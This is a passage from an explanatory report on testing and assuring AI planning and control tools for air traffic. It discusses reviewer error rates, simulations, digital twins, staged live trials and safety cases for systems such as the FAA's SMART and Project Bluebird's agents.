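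Stroeve and colleagues recommend deliberately including wrong advisories in future simulations, adding an indicator of ISA's level of certainty, and having controllers regularly work without ISA. They also want to test ISA's landing-time model on real operations, because the developers trained it on about 1,000 hours of simulator data. Running the controller trial in a simulator of the same airport was a sensible first step, but the trial may have missed errors that would appear in real winds.

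The framework suits an AI planner because it includes the reviewer in what needs testing. But ISA has a much shorter time horizon than a tool like SMART, and its user can look out of the window. An assessment of a flow planner would have to include everyone who reviews its advice and the controller who finally receives the traffic. Much of the effort would go into the simulation, which took roughly 90 days and 8 people for ISA, compared with a day for several of the other methods. Adding planted errors to an existing simulation should take far less work than building a new one.

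### Two errors in a thousand, or five

A simple calculation makes human review look very effective. Suppose that 1 recommendation in 100 is seriously wrong and that reviewers catch 80% of those. Out of 1,000 recommendations, 10 are wrong and 2 get through:

1,000 × 0.01 × (1 − 0.8) = 2

This assumes that reviewers are equally good at catching every kind of serious error. But the 80% might come from tests with visible mistakes, such as a plan that uses a closed runway. Suppose that only 6 of the 10 errors are visible, and that the other 4 come from a weather feed that also supplies the reviewer's display. Reviewers might catch each of those 4 only 10% of the time.

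| Source of the error | Errors per 1,000 recommendations | Share caught | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Something the reviewer can see independently | 6 | 80% | 1.2 |
| Weather data shared with the planner | 4 | 10% | 3.6 |
| Total | 10 | 52% | 4.8 |

Reviewers now miss nearly 5 errors instead of 2, although they are just as good at the task they were tested on. Three-quarters of the missed errors involve weather, which also makes an arrival rate of 36 dangerous. The errors may also occur together, because one faulty data feed can corrupt every recommendation on the same evening.

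Extra reviewers help much less than they seem to. If three people each had an independent 80% chance of catching any error, only 0.08 errors per 1,000 recommendations would get past all of them, or 1 in 12,500. With the shared weather data, about 3 per 1,000 would (6 × 0.2³ + 4 × 0.9³). Even this figure is probably too low, because it assumes the reviewers catch errors independently, and people looking at the same wrong forecast, as SMART's reviewers may be, are unlikely to doubt it independently.

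Giving one reviewer a separate forecast could catch more errors than adding two reviewers. If that reviewer caught 60% of the weather errors, 2.8 errors per 1,000 would get through (6 × 0.2 + 4 × 0.4), slightly fewer than with three reviewers who share the planner's data. All of these catch rates are invented. No experiment described here has measured them for flow managers, so anyone who uses 80% in a safety case needs to show where it came from.

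### What to measure

Rejection rates are easy to collect but also easy to misread, because they don't show how many of the rejected recommendations were bad. Suppose the reviewers in the simple calculation catch 8 of the 10 bad recommendations but also reject 99 of the 990 good ones, for a total of 107, or 10.7%. Someone who rejected 107 at random would have the same rate but catch only about one bad recommendation.

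Woroch and colleagues describe a similar mistake from an earlier experiment. Some participants agreed with an automated aid about as often as it was said to be right, for example 80% of the time. If there are only two choices and people can't tell which advice is wrong, this strategy makes them right 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), while accepting all the advice would make them right 80% of the time.

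The FAA should record two kinds of reviewer mistake separately. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* calls accepting incorrect advice "misuse" and rejecting correct advice "disuse". Misuse lets dangerous plans through, while disuse loses the benefit of the AI's correct plans and may hide how often reviewers spot real errors.

The most direct way to measure misuse is to plant errors in the planner's proposals, which should be done in simulation rather than live traffic. Some errors should be obvious and others subtle, and some should put the same faulty weather data in both the proposal and the reviewer's display. Reviewers should encounter them without warning, among many good recommendations, on both busy and quiet shifts. The sample also has to be large enough to estimate the catch rate with useful precision. If reviewers caught 40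 of 50 independent errors, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 67% to 89%. In the simple calculation, between 1 and 3 errors per 1,000 would then get through.

Review time shows whether a manager could have checked a plan properly. If comparing two forecasts takes four minutes and most approvals take 20 seconds, the safety case can't count that comparison as a routine safeguard. A quick approval isn't necessarily careless, since an experienced manager may recognise a routine reroute at once. The FAA should also record how many other recommendations were waiting during each review, because the damage from poor advice in Woroch and colleagues' experiment depended on workload.

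Recording why reviewers override advice helps separate bad recommendations from matters of preference. Reviewers could choose from a short list of reasons: the weather looks wrong, the sector can't take more traffic, the planner lacks some local information, or the reviewer prefers another solution. They should also give reasons for a random sample of the advice they accept, so that refusing advice doesn't always take more paperwork than accepting it. Someone would then have to compare those reasons with what happened to the traffic. The FAA could start with the eight recommendations that facilities in the Atlanta area turned down.

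## What tests and trials can show

Planted errors can show how well reviewers catch bad advice. The planner and the traffic that results from its plans need separate tests, and the most realistic ones put real flights at risk. Developers and operators have six main methods, listed here from least to most exposure of live traffic.

| Method | Procedure | Claim it can support | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
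| Replay | Run the planner on the data staff had on past days | Its forecasts would have beaten the existing ones | Nobody knows what its plans would have led to |
| Fast-time simulation | Run thousands of modelled evenings under the old and new plans | The new plans do better across many modelled conditions | Anything missing from the model |
| Simulation with staff | Have flow managers and controllers handle simulated traffic | People can use the advice and cope with the traffic it produces | Few participants and few rare events |
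| Shadow operation | Run the planner on live data while nobody acts on its output | It works with real data as they arrive | The traffic still follows the old plan |
| Limited live use | Let staff act on the advice in a few places | People accept the advice, and common outcomes are good | Too few cases to measure rare accidents |
| Monitoring in service | Track errors, queues and reports for as long as the planner is in use | Performance is still as good as it was at approval | It finds a problem only after the problem has affected flights |

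### The missing outcome in a replay

Replaying past traffic is a good way to test forecasts. If the planner predicts 28 landings an hour for a past evening when LaGuardia was full, and 28 aircraft an hour landed, the forecast was right.

It is hard to test a plan by replaying past traffic. Suppose that on a foggy evening, staff limited arrivals to 28 an hour, and 28 landed. In the replay, the new planner proposes 33. If the runway could have taken 33, the new plan would have saved a lot of delay. If it could take only 28, five aircraft would have been waiting after an hour. The records can't show which is true, because staff never sent the runway more than 28 an hour that evening.

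Someone therefore has to simulate the evening under the new plan, and the result depends on the runway capacity they assume. If they take that capacity from the planner's own model, the new plan will look good whether or not the model is right.

A replay could test only part of Bedford's claim, reported by MeriTalk, that SMART could have helped when a storm diverted 19 flights from Reagan National. It could show whether SMART would have predicted the storm's speed from the data available beforehand. It couldn't show how many of the 19 flights would have landed there, because that depends on which reroutes managers and airlines would have accepted and how crowded the other routes would have become. The storm is also a biased test, because Bedford chose it after the existing forecast had failed, and almost any other forecast would have a good chance of looking better on that day. A fair replay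 would also include days when the existing forecast was right.

Developers can check a simulator by running the old plan through it and comparing the simulated queues, holding times and gaps with the recorded ones. This mostly tests the simulator on traffic that the old plan kept under control. The most valuable records come from evenings when the old forecast was badly wrong and too many aircraft arrived, because they show how controllers, crews and airlines dealt with the excess. Such evenings are uncommon, so developers should keep some of these records for checking the simulator instead of using them all to build it.

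Fast-time simulation runs the model without people, much faster than real time. Developers can vary the fog, the departure delays and the mix of aircraft, and compare two plans over 10,000 simulated evenings. This gives a precise estimate of what happens in the simulator. But if the simulated controllers never tire and the simulated pilots always accept a change of runway, more runs won't reveal the failures that tired controllers and reluctant pilots cause.

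### A digital twin of UK airspace

In *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity*, Keane, Pepper and colleagues (2026) set out how a team could show that a simulator is good enough. They work on Project Bluebird, in which the UK air traffic service NATS, the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter have built a digital twin of the upper airspace controlled from London. A digital twin is a simulation tied to data from the real system it represents. The project uses its twin to train and test AI agents for tactical control, and forecasting demand is only a possible later use.

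The framework has the same form as a safety case, but its main claim is that the twin "has sufficient accuracy and fidelity for its intended uses". Accuracy means how closely the twin matches recorded data. Fidelity means how realistically it represents the airspace, including whether it covers all the relevant kinds of instruction that controllers give. Eleven supporting claims fall under four arguments, each of which depends on the one before:

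1. The data that go into the twin are complete, relevant and correct.
2. The twin can replay past traffic accurately from those data, and can generate realistic artificial traffic.
3. Its predictions of aircraft paths match the replayed traffic.
4. AI agents can use the twin, and assessors can measure and understand what the agents do.

This order helps the team locate errors. If an aircraft is in the wrong place during a replay, the fault must be in the data or in how the twin represents the data, because a replay doesn't use the path predictions.

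The evidence for the predictions includes several measures:

| Measure | What it compares | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Along-track, cross-track and vertical error | Predicted and actual position: ahead or behind, to one side, above or below | At least better than the BADA performance table |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance | The largest gap between the shares of simulated and real flights below any given value | None fixed |
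| Wasserstein distance | How far the simulated values must move, on average, to match the real distribution | None fixed |
| Continuous ranked probability score | A range of predicted paths and the one that the aircraft flew | Relative, for example climbs against descents |
| Calibration curve | Predicted ranges and how often they contain the actual value | A 95% range should contain it 95% of the time |

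The researchers compared how long real and simulated Boeing 737-800s took to reach the bottom of their descent, using flights held back from training. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance was 0.158, meaning that the shares of real and simulated descents finished by any given time differed by at most about 16 percentage points. The Wasserstein distance was 32 seconds, which would hardly matter in a forecast of hourly arrivals but is a quarter of the time between landings at a rate of 28 an hour.

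Keane and colleagues set no pass mark for either distance. They first asked whether the distributions looked alike and whether each new version of their model improved on the last. This is reasonable for a research project, but it leaves "sufficient" undefined. They also want evidence of local accuracy, shown separately for each manoeuvre and aircraft type. This is more useful for a planner, because a model that is accurate overall might still predict one aircraft type's descents poorly.

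The twin isn't ready to test an arrival planner. It can't yet simulate holding patterns, which are one of the main ways of coping with a bad plan, and it simplifies the lower airspace around London's airports. Its learned model uses data from July to September 2019, which include no winter traffic. The researchers also measure prediction errors over short intervals, either 6 seconds or the time from one controller instruction to the next, and return the simulated aircraft to its true position after each interval. This suits tactical control but doesn't show how errors would build up over two hours.

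The twin can also simulate one sector while the traffic around it follows the recording. The simulation then can't show how controllers in neighbouring sectors would react if a new plan sent them more aircraft, which the planner's developer needs to know.

Keane and colleagues describe their framework as a map of the evidence still needed to show that the twin is good enough. For operational use, they would want stricter thresholds, a search for ways the twin can fail, and measures of the worst errors instead of average errors.

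According to CAPA's *US FAA Administrator* (2026), Bedford said in May that all three companies competing to build SMART had made digital twins of US airspace. No accuracy figures for those twins are public, so outsiders can't tell how far to trust any test that used them.

### Storm days and other rare conditions

A planner can look good on average because it does well on the many easy evenings. Suppose that storms affect one evening in ten, and that the average forecast errors, in landings an hour, are as follows:

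| | Ordinary evenings | Storm evenings | All evenings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing forecast | 2.0 | 5.0 | 2.3 |
| AI planner | 1.0 | 9.0 | 1.8 |

The AI planner's overall error is 22% lower, but its error is nearly twice as large on storm evenings, when controllers have the least room for extra aircraft.

The remedy is to stratify the results by weather category and runway configuration, reporting each combination separately, but the groups soon become very small. With the FAA's four weather categories and, say, six runway configurations, a year of evenings gives about 15 per combination on average, but most evenings will fall into a few common combinations. Very low cloud with an unusual set of runways might not occur at all. The developer can group such a combination with similar conditions, use simulation, or exclude it from the operational design domain and have staff rely on the existing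 forecast.

When separating training data from test data, it is also better to hold out whole storms than whole days. If a storm lasts from Monday to Wednesday, a model trained on Monday and Wednesday has an unfair advantage when tested on Tuesday. With 12 major storms on record, the developer can train the model 12 times, leaving out a different storm each time. This gives 12 test cases, even if the storms lasted for hundreds of quarter-hours.

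Holding out a whole season of data from training is a harsher test. A model trained without winter data will probably do worse in winter than the version that goes into service, so the result is more a warning about unfamiliar conditions than an estimate of everyday error. Wu and colleagues say that differences between training conditions and actual use could make ground delay plans "suboptimal or even unsafe".

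If the records contain no suitable cases, developers can create some. Keane and colleagues use language models to generate traffic scenarios for their digital twin. They report that, after automated feedback on its mistakes, OpenAI's GPT-5 met all their benchmarks for matching a request, such as having the requested number of aircraft and routes. A scenario can match the request without resembling real traffic, so they also plan to compare the scenarios with held-back real data. They haven't yet added unexpected events such as storms.

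Fault injection tests a different kind of rare condition by deliberately breaking part of the system. The FAA's *Safety Management System Manual* (2026) distinguishes loss of function, when a service is unavailable, from malfunction, when it is inaccurate or less trustworthy. In its examples, losing one source of aircraft positions while others remain has a minimal or minor effect, but wrong positions can have a major effect because controllers act on them.

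Tests of an AI planner should cover both missing data and data that is wrong but plausible. Cutting off the planner's weather feed should set off an alarm. A feed that sends the 16:00 forecast again at 18:00 with a new timestamp is harder to detect, because every value looks plausible. Testers could also leave a closed runway marked as open, or send the same flight plans twice under different identifiers. For each fault, they should record whether anyone noticed, how long it took, and how many departure times had already been sent out.

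Calibration matters because the best plan can change with the stated chance of fog. Of all the evenings with a forecast 30% chance of fog, about 30% should turn out foggy. But with only 20 such evenings, the number of foggy ones could easily be anywhere from 2 to 10 even if the forecast is perfectly calibrated, so a short test will detect only large errors. However, if fog occurs on 30% of evenings, a forecast that gives a 30% chance every evening is well calibrated but useless for deciding when to plan for 28 landings and when to plan for 36.

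### Adding people, then live data

Simulations with staff can test the reviewers and measure how much excess traffic controllers can handle. The FAA's case for SMART assumes that controllers can handle some excess. Testers could send a simulated sector 10%, 20% and then 30% more aircraft than planned, and record spacing, workload and any workarounds controllers use.

The number of sessions limits what this exercise can show. Suppose eight controllers each work through six overloads, for 48 in total. If one overload in 200 leads to a loss of separation, as in the earlier invented hazard, there is a 79% chance that none of the 48 will. The exercise could still reveal warning signs, such as shrinking gaps between aircraft or missed radio calls, which are much more common than losses of separation.

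Shadow operation tests a system on live traffic instead of invented traffic. NASA planned to do this for all US airspace in its SMART-NAS project, which has since ended and is not the FAA's SMART. According to NASA's *SMART-NAS for Safe Trajectory Based Operations Project Description*, simulations would use actual weather, flight plans and airport arrival rates to examine how robust, stable and reliable new methods were in real time.

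Live data can reveal faults that don't appear in a clean archive. Project Bluebird recently gained access to a live feed, which Keane and colleagues expect to need separate processing because its sources and formats differ from those of the historical data. The wind data also differ, because live operation has to use a forecast, while an archive can contain a corrected reconstruction of the actual wind. Keane and colleagues propose warnings for stale data and for conditions the digital twin wasn't built to handle, along with a comparison of live and archived values for the same period.

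Shadow operation also guards well against hindsight. If the system stores every forecast with the time it was made, nobody can adjust it after seeing the weather. But the aircraft still follow the old plan, so the outcome of the new plan remains unknown. Managers may also judge advice less carefully when they know their choice won't affect anyone.

### What 180 flights can show

Limited live use shows what happens when people follow the new advice. For SMART, the FAA has published average time and fuel savings for 180 rerouted flights, but no safety outcomes for those flights and no results for a comparison group.

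Suppose that none of the 180 flights led to an adverse event, such as a loss of separation. If each flight had the same independent chance p of causing one, the chance of seeing none would be (1 − p)¹⁸⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this equal to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/180) ≈ 1.7%

A record with no events would therefore be good evidence only that the rate is below about 1 in 60. Equally good evidence that the rate is below 1 in 100,000 would take about 300,000 flights without an event. At the trial's early pace of three or four reroutes a day, that would take more than 200 years.

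Even the 1.7% figure is too optimistic, because it treats the flights as independent. Flights that avoid the same storm rely on the same forecast, so an error in it affects all of them, and they may enter the same sector within minutes of each other. Press accounts disagree about whether the FAA's 180 flights were all near Washington, but if they include the 29 Delta flights that the Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported for one day in November, about a sixth of the flights shared that day's weather.

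Suppose the 180 flights came from 15 storms, with 12 flights in each. If all the flights in a storm went well or badly together, the trial would contain only 15 independent cases, and the upper bound would be 18% per storm. The outcomes are probably only partly correlated. If the correlation between flights in the same storm were 0.5, a standard correction would divide 180 by 6.5 (1 + 11 × 0.5), leaving the equivalent of about 28 independent flights and an upper bound of roughly 10%.

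Counting events per rerouted flight may also miss harm to other aircraft in the sectors those flights are sent through, so the FAA would have to record events throughout those sectors.

The savings also depend on estimates for routes the flights didn't take, as two published examples show. The Dallas Morning News' *New FAA Artificial-Intelligence Software Is Helping Cut Flight Delays at DFW Airport* describes a cargo flight from Tampa that took a route recommended by SMART and arrived 12 minutes early. The Department of Transportation didn't give the date or the operator. Scripps News' *FAA turns to AI to cut delays and shorten flights nationwide* cites a flight from Tampa to Dallas that saved 42 minutes. These could be two different flights, or the same one if it would have arrived 30 minutes late on its original route.

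A comparison group would replace those estimates with measurements. The FAA could decide at random each morning whether staff receive SMART's advice that day, then compare holding, diversions and peak sector counts between days with and without it. Randomising individual flights would work less well, because moving one flight changes the traffic for others.

Even a randomised trial would take time, because the weather varies so much. Suppose airborne holding on bad-weather days averages 200 minutes, with a standard deviation of 100, and SMART cuts the average by a quarter. To have an 80% chance of detecting that reduction at the usual 5% significance level, the FAA would need about 63 bad-weather days with SMART and 63 without. A 90-day trial would be too short even if the weather were bad every day. Comparing days with similar forecasts would reduce the number needed.

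### A staged trial

A trial plan can stop a project from moving to greater exposure on weak evidence, though it can't remove these limits. An arrival-rate planner for LaGuardia might go through the following stages. The numbers are invented, and a real plan would take its numbers from the safety assessment.

| Stage | Entry criteria | Pass mark | Stop rule and rollback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay and fast-time simulation | An outside team has checked the simulator against evenings when too many aircraft arrived | Lower error than the existing forecast overall, and not clearly worse in any weather category | An undetected stale weather feed sends the planner back to its developer |
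| Simulation with staff | The planner has passed on held-out storms | Reviewers catch 45 of 50 planted errors, and controllers keep the required gaps with eight extra arrivals | A loss of separation caused by the plan halts the exercises until the team has fixed the cause |
| Shadow operation for a year | Live feeds and alarms work | The 90% ranges contain the actual rate in 85% to 95% of busy periods, including in bad weather | A change to the model restarts the year unless the team can show that the old results still apply |
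| Live use at LaGuardia, on evenings with room for holding | Every shift has rehearsed the fallback, and a named official outside the project can halt the trial | Holding and short gaps are no more common than on comparison evenings | Three serious overstatements in the first 50 evenings, or expected holding above 20 minutes, return staff to the existing forecast |
| Other airports, one at a time | Staff have repeated the risk assessment for the new airport | The same as at LaGuardia | A failure at one airport returns it to the existing forecast and pauses expansion |

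Stop rules have to balance false alarms against missed failures. One rule might stop a trial if the planner seriously overstates the rate on three or more of the first 50 evenings. If the planner does so on 1 evening in 50, as its developer promised, the chance of a stop is about 8%. If it does so on 1 evening in 10, the chance is about 89%. These figures assume that evenings are independent, so a long spell of fog could trigger the rule more easily. A stop would only start an investigation.

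Rollback needs preparation because some flights will already have departure times from the planner, and others will be in the air. Staff need a rule for which times to reissue. The existing forecast must still be running, and there must be people who remember how to use it. The developer should also keep the previous version of the model ready, in case retraining caused the fault.

Who can halt a trial matters as much as the rule for halting it. AVweb's *Lawmakers Seek Pause on FAA AI Tool* reports that House members asked how the FAA would assign responsibility if a SMART recommendation contributed to a safety incident. A trial plan should specify this before the first flight, partly because officials who don't know whether they will be held responsible may hesitate to stop the trial.

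Using the AI first in high-altitude airspace, which was the FAA's plan in June according to Broderick, limits the harm from a mistake, but good results with cruising aircraft are weak evidence of how it would handle arrivals in New York. Starting at a busy airport on its easier evenings, then adding harder conditions, would produce more relevant evidence while still limiting the risk.

### Monitoring after approval

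The FAA's manual includes safety performance targets and a monitoring plan in its process for managing risk, and covers what to do when the actual risk turns out higher than predicted. According to the manual, the FAA used to identify risk mainly by checking whether an operation followed the rules or kept aircraft separated, which sometimes missed dangers. The agency now wants to rely more on data about the level of risk.

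Evaluating a planner means looking for signs of trouble well before a loss of separation, such as short gaps between aircraft at the runway threshold or more frequent workarounds. Staff could use the FAA's confidential reporting programme to add details not captured in the measurements.

After approval, the existing forecast could take the AI planner's place in shadow operation. Staff could then keep comparing the two on the same evenings and see whether a rise in errors came from unusual weather or from a decline in the planner. This would take resources to maintain, but it would also keep the fallback working.

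Monitoring is only useful if somebody acts on the results in time. If errors rose every week through the summer, an annual report might show this long after the FAA could have switched back to the previous system.

### Learning from live use

Despite these limits, there is a good case for a small live trial before the evidence is complete. A trial shows how airlines respond to the planner's times, which shadow operation can't. Each evening of the trial also shows what happens when traffic follows the new plan, which replay couldn't, and developers can check their simulator against the result.

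Supporters can also point out that no one could statistically prove in advance how rarely a planning tool would cause accidents, so requiring such proof before any trial would make the existing process's faults permanent. Less evidence can justify a trial if earlier tests have found no serious problem, a single error can affect little traffic, and staff can detect and reverse it quickly.

This is a reason to prefer small trials to large ones. Within weeks, a trial in a few regions should start to reveal technical faults, common forecasting errors and advice that managers won't accept. Expanding to the whole country exposes many more flights to any faults, so it should be done only to answer a question that a smaller trial can't.

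## How the safety case changes with time horizon and authority

A small live trial can be reasonable for a tool that suggests departure times, because people have hours to correct a bad suggestion. The same trial would be much harder to defend for software that turns aircraft by itself. Four imaginary systems serving LaGuardia show how the evidence changes between those extremes:

- A schedule adviser suggests, a week ahead, that airlines move some flights out of crowded half-hours. Airlines can ignore it.
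- A delay adviser suggests reroutes or a ground delay program about two hours before the traffic arrives. Command Center staff decide.
- An arrival manager proposes a landing order 30 minutes before touchdown. Controllers can change it.
- An automatic controller sends speed and heading instructions straight to the cockpit while a human controller supervises.

| | Schedule adviser | Delay adviser | Arrival manager | Automatic controller |
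|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst credible outcome | Later planners fail to thin out a crowded evening, and controllers are overloaded | Flights from many airports reach a fogbound runway together, and a controller loses separation between two | A late change of order leaves too small a gap close to the runway | The software turns one aircraft into another's path, and they collide |
| Time to correct | Days | About ten minutes before the first flights leave; after that, only holding or diversion for those flights | Minutes | Seconds, or a minute or two |
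| Who can intervene | Airlines and flow managers, then everyone who handles the traffic on the day | Command Center staff, local managers, dispatchers and controllers | Controllers and pilots | The supervising controller and pilots |
| Main evidence | Replays of past weeks; simulations of the suggested schedule in each weather category | Held-out storms, planted errors for reviewers, simulated overloads | Simulator sessions with controllers; measured gaps at the runway threshold | Exhaustive checks where possible, injected faults, long shadow operation |
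| Fallback | The published schedule | The existing forecast, with a ground stop if needed | The controller's own order | The supervising controller, by voice |
| What would invalidate the case | Airlines lose the right to refuse | Reviewers lose their separate weather forecast | A new order takes effect unless somebody objects | Traffic grows beyond what the supervisor could take over |

Any of the four systems could contribute to a collision, but they differ in how many other failures would have to happen first. A mistake by the schedule adviser could lead to a collision only if flow managers, the Command Center and controllers all missed or mishandled it. A wrong turn instruction from the automatic controller could lead to one if the supervisor and the pilots failed to react within a minute.

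### More time and less certainty

A longer horizon helps partly because staff get new information before they decide. By the evening of the flight, they have a weather forecast that didn't exist when the schedule adviser made its suggestion, so their decision is a more independent check than a second person's approval of the original forecast would be.

Planning a week ahead makes the advice less certain, because nobody can say on a Monday whether fog will reach LaGuardia at 18:00 the following Monday. The schedule adviser does not need that forecast if it compares the planned traffic with the arrival rates for all four weather categories. Its safety case then needs to show only that staff could handle the schedule in any of the four categories.

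A longer horizon also lets one mistake affect more flights. If the adviser has the wrong reopening date for a closed runway, it could suggest too many flights for every evening until somebody notices. A wrong turn at first affects only the turning aircraft and those near it, although a fault in the automatic controller's software could produce the same wrong turn in every sector that uses it.

### Horizon and authority act separately

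Higher authority removes the people who would have reviewed an output before it took effect. A shorter horizon removes the chance to correct it afterwards. Suppose that 20 outputs in every 1,000 contain a serious error, and that a reviewer catches half of them. If the output takes effect two hours later, staff correct 80% of the remaining errors in time. If it takes effect within minutes, they correct none. With these invented figures, the number of uncorrected errors per 1,000 outputs would be:

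| | A person approves the output | The output takes effect automatically |
|---|---|---|
| Two hours ahead | 2 | 4 |
| Minutes ahead | 10 | 20 |

Removing the reviewer doubles the number of errors at either horizon, and shortening the horizon multiplies the number by five, with or without review. But if forecasts made two hours ahead were three times as likely to be seriously wrong, the top row would rise to 6 and 12. An automatic planner working two hours ahead would then let through more errors than a reviewed tool working minutes ahead.

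Existing tools that combine time horizon and authority differently need different safety arguments. CASA, Europe's slot allocator, has a long horizon and high authority, so its safety case would have to rely on the allocation rules, the people who set the hourly rate, and the hours in which staff can still step in. A conflict alert has a short horizon and low authority, so its safety case would have to show that it sounds early enough to be useful and that false alarms are rare enough for controllers to keep responding to it.

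### Two safety cases

The schedule adviser's case could have the same parts as the digital twin case by Keane and colleagues, including a stated context that limits the top claim. That claim might be that when airlines follow the adviser's suggestions, traffic at LaGuardia is no more likely to exceed what controllers can safely handle. The context is that the advice comes a week ahead, that airlines may refuse it, and that the Command Center still sets the arrival rate on the day. Five claims would support it:

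1. No suggestion puts more flights into a half-hour than the airport's limit allows. A separate program counts them.
2. Staff can handle the suggested schedule in bad weather with ordinary ground delays. Simulations at each weather category's arrival rate provide the evidence.
3. The adviser's demand forecasts are at least as accurate as the existing ones, including in holiday weeks that the developer kept out of the training data.
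4. Staff still make a fresh decision on the day. Their records show that they set rates from current forecasts and don't assume that the adviser has already dealt with the problem.
5. Losing the adviser does no harm, because airlines can fly the schedule they have already published.

The case assumes that airlines won't respond to the advice by bunching their flights somewhere else. The first three claims concern the adviser's output, and the other two concern the people and procedures around it. Because of those two, the case can hold even if the forecasts are often wrong.

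For the automatic controller, the top claim might be that aircraft under its control are no more likely to lose separation than aircraft under a qualified human controller. The context would state the boundaries of the airspace, the permitted weather, the largest number of aircraft and the number of supervisors. The supporting claims are more demanding:

1. Each instruction leaves the aircraft safely apart even if no further instruction follows.
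2. This remains true when the wind forecast is wrong, an aircraft climbs slowly or a pilot responds late.
3. The software recognises missing or stale radar data and hands over control while the aircraft are still well apart.
4. Each instruction reaches the right aircraft, and the software notices if the crew doesn't follow it.
5. The supervisor can take over at any permitted level of traffic. The evidence comes from unannounced failures in a simulator, after hours in which nothing has gone wrong.
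6. The conflict alert and the airborne collision avoidance system don't depend on the software or its data.

The first four claims are about the software's own behaviour, and the safety case can't rely on downstream controllers instead, because the software is doing their job. The fifth claim may conflict with the reason for buying the system. If a person can manage 15 aircraft and the software can manage 20, the supervisor can serve as a fallback only when there are 15 or fewer.

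### Checking every case

Developers can sometimes check short-horizon software far more completely than they could check a planner. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, worked on simplified versions of a future airborne collision avoidance system. The full system's logic is a table that gives the best advice for every combination of positions and directions, but the table is too big for the memory of current aircraft computers. The researchers trained small neural networks to reproduce it. Their best networks matched at least 97% of the entries, and a small correction table stored the rest. They tested every entry, so they could show that the combination always gives the same advice as the original table.

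This guarantee covers the points on the researchers' grid but not the spaces between them, and in the horizontal version both aircraft fly at one fixed speed. It also assumes that the original table is right. Even a check this limited doesn't exist for a model that forecasts LaGuardia's arrival rate, because nobody has a table of correct rates for every future evening. An automatic controller falls between these two examples. A developer might exhaustively check its instructions for two aircraft, but there would be too many combinations to check with 15 aircraft, changing wind and pilots who respond at different speeds.

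### Project Bluebird's agents

Project Bluebird, which built the digital twin of UK airspace, has tested software much closer to the automatic controller. In its simulations, AI agents tell aircraft to turn, climb or descend without waiting for approval. Keane and colleagues place them between EASA's Levels 2 and 3. According to *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (2026), human controllers can watch an agent, question it, step in or replay what it did.

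*Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* reports results for two agents. Hawk follows rules that its developers wrote after interviewing experts and studying training material. Falcon plans each aircraft's path as a series of waypoints and heights, then improves the paths with an evolutionary algorithm, which generates many variations and builds on the better ones. Neither agent is a model trained on past traffic, so the results provide useful evidence about automatic control but little about learning assurance.

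The project based its test on the five-month basic course that NATS gives to trainee controllers. Trainees practise on about 30 simulated exercises in an invented sector called Medway, where aircraft must stay at least 5 nautical miles or 1,000 feet apart. Instructors designed the conflicts in these exercises by hand. Trainees have to deal with aircraft catching up with each other, crossing or flying head-on, while getting each one to an agreed height before it leaves the sector.

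The Bluebird team rebuilt the exercises in the digital twin. Developers could use the practice exercises freely, but the team kept three 30-minute exam exercises hidden from the agents. An instructor watched each exam and wrote a report on four skills, and a certified assessor used the reports to decide the final grades. A candidate has to be satisfactory in all four skills to pass.

| Skill | Falcon, January 2025 | Hawk, January 2025 | Hawk, August 2025 |
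|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory |
| Controlling | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |
| Planning | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |
| Coordination with other sectors | Satisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |

Hawk improved because its developers learned from the written reports what to fix. In January, some of its aircraft missed their agreed heights, and one missed by enough to involve two other sectors. The developers made Hawk give those heights more priority, spot conflicts earlier and move aircraft into position sooner. In August, every aircraft left at the right height. But the published account describes only one set of three exam exercises, so Hawk probably took the same exam twice. Some of the improvement may therefore be specific to those exercises.

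The assessors said that no aircraft lost separation under either agent. Both agents still got poor safety grades because they didn't always *ensure* separation, meaning that their instructions sometimes left aircraft safe only if things went as predicted. For Hawk, an assessor noted one unsafe instruction and six failures to ensure separation.

Suppose one aircraft has to climb through another's altitude where their routes cross. A controller can first clear it to 1,000 feet below the other aircraft, then clear it higher once they have passed. If the radio fails before the second clearance, they are still safe. She could instead clear the whole climb, relying on the computer's prediction that they will pass 6 miles apart. They may well do so, but a slow climb or an unexpected wind could bring them closer together.

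The same distinction would be useful for AI planners. Planning for 36 landings an hour at LaGuardia may cause no trouble for months if there is no fog. To meet a standard like the instructors', the planner's developer would have to show that aircraft stay safely apart when there is fog.

The test has large gaps as a basis for a safety case. Three exercises without a loss of separation can't rule out, at 95% confidence, a chance of up to 63% of a loss in each exercise (1 − 0.05^(1/3)). The agents sent instructions through the simulator's software, so nobody assessed how they would talk to pilots. The team could switch off the wind for agents that couldn't handle it, and fixed the agreements with neighbouring sectors in advance. A human trainee who passes this course still has to complete more advanced training before controlling real traffic.

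The grades seem reasonably consistent. The team asked at least seven instructors to mark each of 19 recordings, some of trainees and some of agents. The instructors' rankings agreed moderately well, with an average correlation of 0.59 (1 would be perfect agreement), and were about as consistent for agents as for trainees. Because agreement was only moderate, a safety case that relied on such grades should use several instructors.

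According to *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (2026), Project Bluebird plans to put a newer agent through the same kind of test and check whether people can follow its reasoning. The project also hopes to run a shadow trial on live traffic in one sector.

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control*, a published case study, describes a hypothetical further step in which a learned agent advises on live traffic. The agent is a small neural network trained by trial and error in simulation, and its developers would stop it learning before the live trial. It would suggest turns and changes of height to a controller, who would decide whether to pass them to the pilot. The agent would therefore have much less authority than in the simulations, although its horizon would be just as short. The trial would cover one sector, with a dedicated safety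 officer and a board that could halt it.

The case study assumes that this agent has already passed the NATS-based test. The published results cover only Hawk and Falcon, neither of which passed, so this assumption is best read as part of the imagined scenario. The case study is more useful for its warnings that a radar gap or an old flight plan could make the agent's suggestions unreliable without the agent or the controller detecting the problem, and that the UK has no established way to approve a learned agent for this job.

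### Arrival and spacing tools

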